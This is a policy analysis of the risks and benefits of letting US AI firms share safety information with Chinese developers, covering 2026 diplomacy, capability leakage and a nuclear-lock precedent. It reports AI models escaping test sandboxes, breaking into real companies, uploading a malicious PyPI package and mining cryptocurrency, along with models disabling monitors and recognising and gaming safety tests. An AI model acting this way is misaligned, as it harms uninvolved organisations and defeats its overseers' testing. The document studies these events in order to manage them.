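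Before the September 2026 talks, Singer told ThePrint that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models sufficiently. China may therefore request safety information partly to learn what American models can do and partly to make its own models safer. These motives are hard to separate because a good test report serves both.

### What the two governments have agreed

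The official talks resumed after a gap of two years. MacCarthy and Schonander say the previous round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks more as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, while Washington saw them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

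After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. In the statements MacCarthy and Schonander quote, neither Bessent nor the ministry said what companies may exchange.

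In September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. In practice, then, the governments had adopted the separation that McGuire and the Brookings writers wanted, at least for chips.

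When Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on September 25, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American version calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it. The quoted passages do not define an incident or specify who may report one, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the broader Chinese statement as "light on details".

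When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account does not cover exchanges between companies. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

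The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on Monday of the same week, the kind of timing Xiao had asked both governments to avoid. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official with that view could still support a channel for urgent warnings, but would have much more reason to object if companies wanted to send Chinese developers a method that also improved the developers' models.

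These announcements do not authorize an American company to send a Chinese developer anything that would otherwise need a license. A joint statement by two presidents does not change BIS's regulations. The September agreement gives only American officials a way to tell Beijing that a dangerous model is loose.

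## Would sharing safety information with Chinese developers lower catastrophic risk?

Sharing safety information with Chinese developers would probably lower catastrophic risk a little, mainly through urgent warnings and a few test methods that companies cannot publish. Any single item prevents a catastrophe only if four conditions hold. An American company must know something about a danger, the Chinese developer must not already know it, the developer must act on it, and that action must prevent harm that would have crossed a border. If each condition held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time.

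The last link is fairly strong, because Chinese models are already in use abroad. According to Reuters, they account for about 60 percent of the text that US companies process through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The earlier links are weaker. Companies often fail to notice an incident in time to warn anyone. A developer that receives a testing method may lack the computing power or the motive to use it. It is also often unclear whether an alignment fix for one model will work on another.

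### The break-ins of 2026

AI companies measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The target is supposed to be fictional, and the test environment is usually sealed off from the internet. OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

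The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company started on July 23 and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

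In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers install Python software from. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded the target was real.

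Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's statement, which blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and it stopped when it identified the companies as real.

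These incidents come close to a natural experiment on whether a warning from one developer helps another, though none of them was a catastrophe.

### Would a warning have helped?

Anthropic's response is good evidence that warnings can work. Some of its incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for three months, until a rival's disclosure led the company to find them in two days. But that warning was public, so a Chinese developer could have acted on it just as quickly without an export exception.

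An earlier warning would have done more good. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If the company had noticed it at the time and alerted Irregular's other customers, Google's tests in May might have run on properly sealed machines. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues caused the incidents at the different labs. Nobody sent a warning in January because nobody knew about the incident. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either. Better monitoring would have fixed this problem, which export rules do not affect.

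Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. A Chinese developer that was not a customer would not have received that notice, but it also would not have had that fault. It could still have used the general lessons, which were to confirm that test machines are offline, check that fictional company names don't match real websites, tell the model which systems it may attack, and read the logs. Anthropic published nearly all of these lessons.

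A private alert from Google about the Gemini incidents could have told other developers something new at first, but by August 5 it would have added little. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google did not go public when Irregular informed it in late July, so outsiders learned of the incidents about seven weeks later. By August 5, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all described break-ins, and Anthropic and Meta had traced theirs to configuration errors.

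The flaw that OpenAI's models exploited makes a better case for private alerts. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes it from the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta because OpenAI's agent found its own way out. Publishing the details of such a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers, but keeping quiet leaves every other lab that uses the same software exposed. A private warning with repair instructions avoids both problems. A Chinese developer would benefit if it used the same software, which is plausible for a popular open-source tool but unlikely for a system that OpenAI built for itself.

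A fast alert can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that diagnosis in September, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. A developer that acted on the July account would have sealed its test machines without changing its model's training. Alerts therefore need follow-ups, and a good follow-up contains much more technical detail than the first message.

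Chinese developers might also distrust a warning from an American rival. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) raised the possibility that the disclosures were partly commercial hype, and quoted an Imperial College London academic who said one company's warning "conveniently serves as an ad". A confidential alert has no advertising value, so engineers might take it more seriously. Chinese developers seem to respond quickly to warnings from their own government. According to Xiao, Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. Alibaba might therefore respond faster to an alert relayed by Beijing than to the same alert from Anthropic.

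American companies may overlook warnings too. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in March 2026, developers affiliated with Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorization and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. Anthropic says its own review began after OpenAI's disclosure four months later.

An alert could reduce risk even if no developer changed anything. Xiao worries that a government with little time and information could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If the Mythos 5 package had infected a Chinese power company, a prompt explanation that it came from a botched test might have done much to prevent retaliation. But Beijing would want that explanation from Washington, so a channel between the governments would help more here than allowing companies to share the information.

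### What Chinese developers test, and what they lack

Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but Reuters notes that the rules do not cover later modifications. This is a large gap for open-weight models, which users can retrain. By January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and RAND suggested that American policymakers could learn from that experience.

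Work on models that deceive people or act against instructions seems to be growing. *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that ByteDance's AI research division announced an Alignment & Preparedness department on October 14 and began hiring worldwide. Later that month, Fangcun Yueqian, a Chinese testing organization, published a safety evaluation in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had improved markedly on several measures. The evaluation included Agentic Misalignment, a test Anthropic researchers published in 2025. Chinese evaluators already use American methods when those methods are public, so sharing an unpublished protocol would help only if it offered something the public ones don't.

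Sharing safety information might give Chinese developers test scenarios that models do not recognize as tests. In the DeepSeek evaluation, models showed awareness of being tested in 77 to 95 percent of cases when a scenario contained an obvious safety conflict, and in 25 to 67 percent when it looked like ordinary engineering or research. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

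American labs have not solved this problem either. 新智元 cites an audit by Apollo Research, a testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, up from 27.7 percent for its predecessor. American companies do have private test scenarios, which they keep off the internet partly so that future models won't learn them in training.

Sending such a scenario to another developer makes it less useful as a test, because the recipient can train on it. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A Chinese developer under pressure to show good safety results could train on a shared protocol in the same way, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. An independent Chinese tester would be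 a better recipient than the company that built the model.

Computing power is another constraint. Unnamed industry observers cited by Reuters have the impression that many Chinese labs lack the resources for extensive safety training and concentrate on capabilities. Their claim concerns training more than testing, but thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The runs in which the incidents occurred took between 10 and 34 hours each. A lab with too few chips could not do this even with good instructions, and US chip controls are meant to keep chips scarce in China.

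A lab can save some of that effort by using a good protocol to decide where to look. Anthropic missed the Mythos 5 problem in its tests before release because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. A small lab could build that test cheaply once someone had described it. But Anthropic has already described it publicly, so the exception would add only the details the company withheld.

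The hardest part of the argument to establish is that a Chinese developer would delay releasing a model that failed a safety test. The developer would lose money and users by delaying, even if the test were better. Beijing could require the delay through its pre-release review, so sharing evaluation protocols with the reviewers would also be useful. But the reviewers are government officials, and an American company would be even more reluctant to help them than to help a Chinese developer.

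### Do alignment methods carry over between models?

An alignment finding helps a Chinese developer only if the method works on a model trained differently and on different data. Some techniques clearly carry over. Developers in both countries use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. But researchers published that technique years ago, and the unpublished findings that an exception would cover are newer and less tested.

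In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging because it suggests that a lab can fix behavior in models other than its own flagship products. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, or about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

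The same result also reduces the value of sharing. If agents can find good fixes for well-understood failures, a Chinese developer with capable agents can find them too and has less need for safety information from the United States, though it would still need the computing power to run the search.

Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. A Chinese developer could copy the approach with its own principles, which would probably differ from Anthropic's. But the experiments tested only whether the training carried over to new situations in Anthropic's models, and did not test whether the method would work on another company's model.

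Anthropic had trouble explaining differences even among its own models. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while its successors Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. The company searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the incident. It also found that more alignment exercises during training reduced such reasoning on a separate test, and it thinks this may explain part of the improvement. That finding is useful to another developer, but far from enough to tell them how to get the same improvement.

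Safety findings might transfer more easily to a Chinese model that learned from an American one. US officials accuse Moonshot, a Beijing developer, of training its Kimi K3 model on output from Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the accusation. If it is true, Kimi K3 may have acquired some of Claude's behaviors, and findings about Claude may apply to it unusually well, though this is speculation.

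### What publication leaves out

Companies can share published findings without an exception, and most of the useful information described above is public, including both alignment studies and the transcript of the Mythos 5 run. An exception would therefore help only with material that companies cannot or will not publish.

Some safety information would be dangerous to publish, such as an unrepaired software flaw or the reference answers to a test of weapons knowledge. Test scenarios that models have not seen would lose their value if published, and releasing some records of an incident could harm its victims. Anthropic said in July that it could not yet release its other transcripts without exposing the organizations its models had attacked, though it later agreed to give wide access to METR, an independent evaluator. A company could in principle share such material with a few Chinese recipients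 under similar conditions.

Companies also withhold information because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable, and an exception would do little to change that. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against lower-cost Chinese models, according to Reuters, and neither is likely to share a training method that would make those models more attractive to customers. They have more reason to share a warning about a flaw in widely used software, because an attack through a competitor's systems could reach their own.

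The exception itself would contribute even less, because it would matter mainly for recipients on the Entity List and for tests that contain weapons science. BIS is investigating whether firms like Moonshot are using advanced American chips illegally. If it listed Moonshot, the exception could matter more, because US developers could no longer freely send ordinary technical memos to one of China's strongest developers. The exception could matter less if Congress required more public disclosure. After the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal "disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations".

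Public warnings don't always reach the people who need them. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers at Frontier Security, an American company, said in August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government cyber-testing environment. In that case, the people running the test most needed a warning, and an American company can warn colleagues in Britain far more easily than it can warn developers in Beijing.

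### Locks for a rival's weapons

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A PAL is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code, which guards against thieves and officers who might act without orders. Some of the sharing was public. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

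Both sides gained, because neither wanted a Soviet officer to start a war on his own authority. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this success with later refusals. The Clinton administration turned down China's request for help with similar locks in the 1990s, largely because officials feared that explaining modern locks would reveal too much about American warheads. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing the technology with Pakistan, where it worried that militants might get hold of a weapon. It gave Pakistan security equipment and training, but not the locks. Technical help with Pakistan's weapons was legally awkward because the country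 had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. RAND also mentions a worry that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

The United States had reasons to want all three arsenals secure, so its interests alone do not explain why it helped only one of these countries. Ding attributes the difference to how complex the technology is and how well the experts on each side know each other. Building a basic lock takes little more than the idea, which can be shared in a speech. Modern locks depend on practical know-how that engineers pass on by working together. Ding argues that engineers need trust from earlier cooperation to do this, because they must avoid disclosing how the weapon itself works. RAND draws the same lesson for AI and recommends modest contact between American and Chinese experts now so that closer cooperation is possible later.

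Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, civil nuclear power and its safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, with China "eager to learn". But two decades of civil cooperation did not build enough trust to sustain contact between their weapons laboratories, which began only in the 1990s and ended within a few years amid accusations of Chinese espionage.

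AI may have a similar gap between open and secret work. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Those collaborations mostly involve publishable research. A smaller group of engineers knows how a leading company trains its unreleased models. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly.

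### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Soviet case supports publishing safety information more than it supports an exception. McNaughton's speech was public, like a company's blog post about a testing failure. An exception would cover details too sensitive to publish, which are more like the modern locks that the United States refused to explain to China.

A lock is also a separate component, and engineers can test whether it works. Alignment depends on how the whole model behaves, and the available tests are much less reliable, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. A company could share an alignment finding in good faith and still make the recipient more confident in the method than is justified.

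In the nuclear cases, the officials who weighed the danger also controlled the technology. With AI, companies hold much of the knowledge while governments have the authority to manage a crisis, a split Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". An exception would let companies decide whether to share information with their competitors. They might withhold useful information for commercial reasons, or share harmful information because they don't have access to the intelligence that would have led an official to refuse.

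The recipient's incentives also differ. Soviet leaders wanted locks because an unauthorized launch could have destroyed their own country. A Chinese developer wants its model to follow instructions, but it may see less benefit in preventing a customer abroad from using that model for an attack. The nuclear precedent therefore applies better to findings that help developers control their own systems than to findings that help them prevent misuse by others.

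Finally, safeguards on a publicly released AI model may not stay in place the way a lock on a guarded warhead does. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Shanghai forum in July that such releases are irreversible and that their safeguards are easier to remove, according to Reuters. Even if a developer applied an American alignment finding perfectly, a stranger could train the improvement out after the model's release.

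## What AI capabilities could leak along with safety information?

Most safety documents would give a Chinese developer little help in building more powerful AI, but a few could give a lot. Alignment findings are the most likely to leak capabilities because they describe how an American company trains its models. Evaluation protocols come next, and incident alerts leak the least. How much a leak helps also depends on how soon the recipient would have learned the same thing elsewhere. The best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, and Chinese developers have more useful sources of help than safety memos.

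### How safety work makes models more capable

Some safety methods directly improve the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Raters can mark down harmful or dishonest answers, and they also reward clear ones that follow instructions, so the training also makes a chatbot much more useful. When OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but lacked this training. RAND points out that the method works for any values the raters hold, so a developer could use it to teach Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

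A test of a dangerous skill can become training material for that skill. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The developer needs tasks and an automatic way to score them, and a good test contains both. For example, ExploitBench, a hacking test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets toward turning each flaw into a working attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Partial scores would also make such a test more useful for training, because a model would be rewarded for getting closer even if it never completed an attack. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, already uses reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so adding one more would probably be routine.

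Sharing testing methods can leak capabilities even when the test tasks aren't shared. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance, since a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is valuable in evaluations but also greatly improved performance on many ordinary tasks. Developers have since built this technique into some reasoning models. An unpublished trick for bringing out a model's hacking skills would be as useful to a hacker as to an evaluator.

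Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, can suggest designs that need less computing power. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trying to understand how models learn from the text in front of them described "induction heads", small circuits that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, a Stanford-led team sought a more efficient replacement for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. The team used similar copying tasks to find out what earlier efficient designs could not do, and then built one that could. RAND says interpretability has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Efficiency is especially valuable to developers short of advanced chips, as many in China are.

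An incident report can reveal details of the system that failed. To explain why a model switched off its monitor, an engineer may have to describe the model's design, its training data, what its training rewarded and how the monitor worked. Reports can also expose security weaknesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A full account of how they caught one attempt would help others avoid detection.

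An alert that includes a repair could also help its recipient attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the American research group Epoch AI. This is not strictly capability leakage, because no model improves.

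Safety information may also encourage a developer to take more risks, even if no technical secret leaks. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes that could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". For instance, a more controllable model is more attractive for military use, even if it is still too unreliable to be used that way.

### Comparing areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI everywhere or help the rival catch up. It could expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also let the rival do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

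They apply these risks to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures and best practices, including common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure is shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of models, and evaluation protocols belong in this area rather than under protocols.

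| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely, though some mathematical checks could reveal unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if the parties check only claims they both already know | Possible, since inspectors could see hardware and security systems | Possible, through a backdoor that lets a rival fake compliance |
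| Protocols | Unlikely, because they write down existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already have that knowledge | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct opening, though states may bend standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools speed up all AI research | Less likely, since both sides use the same system and can see each other's progress | Possible for national computing systems, unlikely for general testing software | Serious, through misuse of computing power or hidden backdoors |
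| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though a hard test can become a target | Possible, through methods that bring out a model's best performance | Likely for hacking, unlikely for false or biased content | Limited for shared test questions, greater for joint tests that give access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues think it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the harder two. They consider verification easier because the parties can agree in advance on what each will learn. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

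The framework has two limits as a guide to an export exception. It covers joint research, and the danger of backdoors is much lower when a company only sends a document. It also has no separate category for alignment, even though Bucknall and colleagues cite human-feedback training as a safety technique that improves performance. An alignment finding that explains how to train a model would probably score worse than a typical evaluation on both capability risks.

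RAND took a more cautious position in January 2025, a few months before Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Its commentary suggests avoiding technical cooperation and concentrating on risk management and incident reporting. Suitable topics would include "red lines" for dangerous behavior and lessons from running a government safety institute. Bucknall and colleagues would class most of these topics as protocols, so they and RAND largely agree on where to start. But Bucknall and colleagues would also consider technical research on verification and tests of non-sensitive subjects.

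RAND mostly uses "incident reporting" to mean how to run a reporting system. But its reasoning counts against sending a detailed account of how an unreleased American model escaped its test environment, and would also exclude most unpublished alignment findings.

### Do safety and capability rise together?

Safety and capability do not always rise together, so a useful safety finding does not necessarily help a developer build more powerful AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined the results of standard ability tests into a single score for each of dozens of language models, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks tracked general ability closely, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, but tests of bias did not. On a test of weapons-related knowledge, more capable models were rated less safe.

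This is weaker evidence of leakage than it may seem. The study compared finished models, and a more capable model may do better on a truthfulness test simply because it knows more facts. This does not mean that a method for making models truthful would make them more capable. The study does show that the label "safety" is unreliable, since a company could sincerely describe a finding as safety research even if it mostly affected general ability.

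More recent models show that strong capabilities don't always come with strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Zhipu's model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. It also cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But the paper reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so they have an interest in this comparison.

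Moonshot, by contrast, measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to Maier. Moonshot still reported a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the release. If Moonshot's figures are right, the company weakened one dangerous skill without giving up much general coding ability.

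Safety also has several parts, and a model can do better on some than on others. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

These comparisons involve only a few models, so they are suggestive at best. They fit the idea that findings about how to make a model refuse requests or lose a dangerous skill would leak little general capability. Findings about how to make a model follow complicated instructions or work reliably through a long task would leak much more, because customers pay for those qualities.

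### The gap between Chinese and American models

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures the gap from the first closed model that reached the same score, in this case Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. But people could use K3.1 Pro online from October 24, when the gap was only about 53 days.

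Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train toward a public test, even by accident, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer than they are.

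Open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which GLM-5.3 has the top score among open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

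Individual models can be further behind in hacking than these figures suggest. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it rests on this single test. GLM-5.2, however, was stronger in hacking than in general ability. CAISI compared its general ability to that of an American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026.

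All these estimates compare public models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. An unpublished safety memo will often concern a model that the company has not released, so a leak from it could reveal methods that are more than 93 days ahead.

Even a few weeks might matter more in the future. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of months could still be important if AI progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research.

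### What Chinese developers can already learn from

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the largest alternative source of capability. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance several-fold, though it admits the evidence is patchy. In one experiment, about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to pass DeepSeek-R1's abilities on to other models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

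Distillation doesn't explain all of Chinese labs' progress. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee in April 2026 that it can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs were making genuine innovations of their own. DeepSeek published a more efficient form of attention that Zhipu adopted, and Moonshot developed another that lets a model handle up to a million tokens at once. According to 佘, Moonshot credits such designs for Kimi K3's improvement. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation, because it was better than K3 even though Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against copying. But K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, and Moonshot could have trained it on outputs it had collected earlier, so this isn't strong evidence either way.

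Chinese developers can also rebuild what American labs invent. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, found that by December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a combined score of 94.1 to 95.5.

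American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor also build specialized training data and sell it to AI labs. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) says that US firms are selling such data to Chinese labs and that policymakers "completely ignore" the business. It would be strange to stop one company from sending Zhipu a memo about honesty while another could sell training data to Zhipu's competitors. But Dagher wants the government to end these sales. If it did, and American companies also got better at blocking distillation, a leaked memo would become more valuable by comparison.

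### What a restricted memo would add

A safety memo can contain the reasons a method works and a record of what failed, both of which the other sources mostly lack. A model's outputs show how it behaves but not how the company trained it, and published papers tend to report successes. This knowledge would be especially useful to a lab that is short of computing power. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A list of failed experiments could let them skip some of these experiments. Anthropic would gain less from a similar list, since it spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as those two companies combined.

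Suppose the training fix in the memo about a model that switched off its monitor solved a problem that makes up 2 percent of the work separating a Chinese lab from the American frontier. Sharing the fix would shorten a 93-day gap by about two days. The 2 percent is invented, but even if the figure were several times larger, the lab would probably gain less from the fix than it could from distillation. The lab might also find the fix on its own before it finished training its next model, which would make the leak even smaller.

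A rare safety memo could be worth far more than the average one. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had written a memo in early 2024 about how to monitor the reasoning of the unreleased o1. It would have been a real safety document, but it would also have revealed that training a model to reason at length worked, which was one of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab has achieved something, others know it is possible and put more effort into it. A rule based on the leakage from an average memo would not account for cases like this.

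### Ranking the three kinds of information

Alignment findings carry the greatest risk of leaking capabilities because the useful part is usually a training method. A company can't explain how it made a model more honest without revealing something about the model's data, rewards or design. A way to make a model refuse questions about nerve agents would help with little else, but a way to stop it from cheating on long programming tasks would also make it a better programmer. Unpublished interpretability research is harder to judge because months may pass before anyone notices that it suggests a cheaper design.

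Evaluation protocols usually leak less capability, since a test measures a model without explaining how to improve it. A test for bias or deception would give a recipient little general capability. Hacking tests are the main exception, especially if they include tasks, automatic scoring and worked solutions. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, which left few for Moonshot to distill. A detailed hacking test could supply some of the skill that distillation did not, and might leak more hacking ability than almost any alignment finding.

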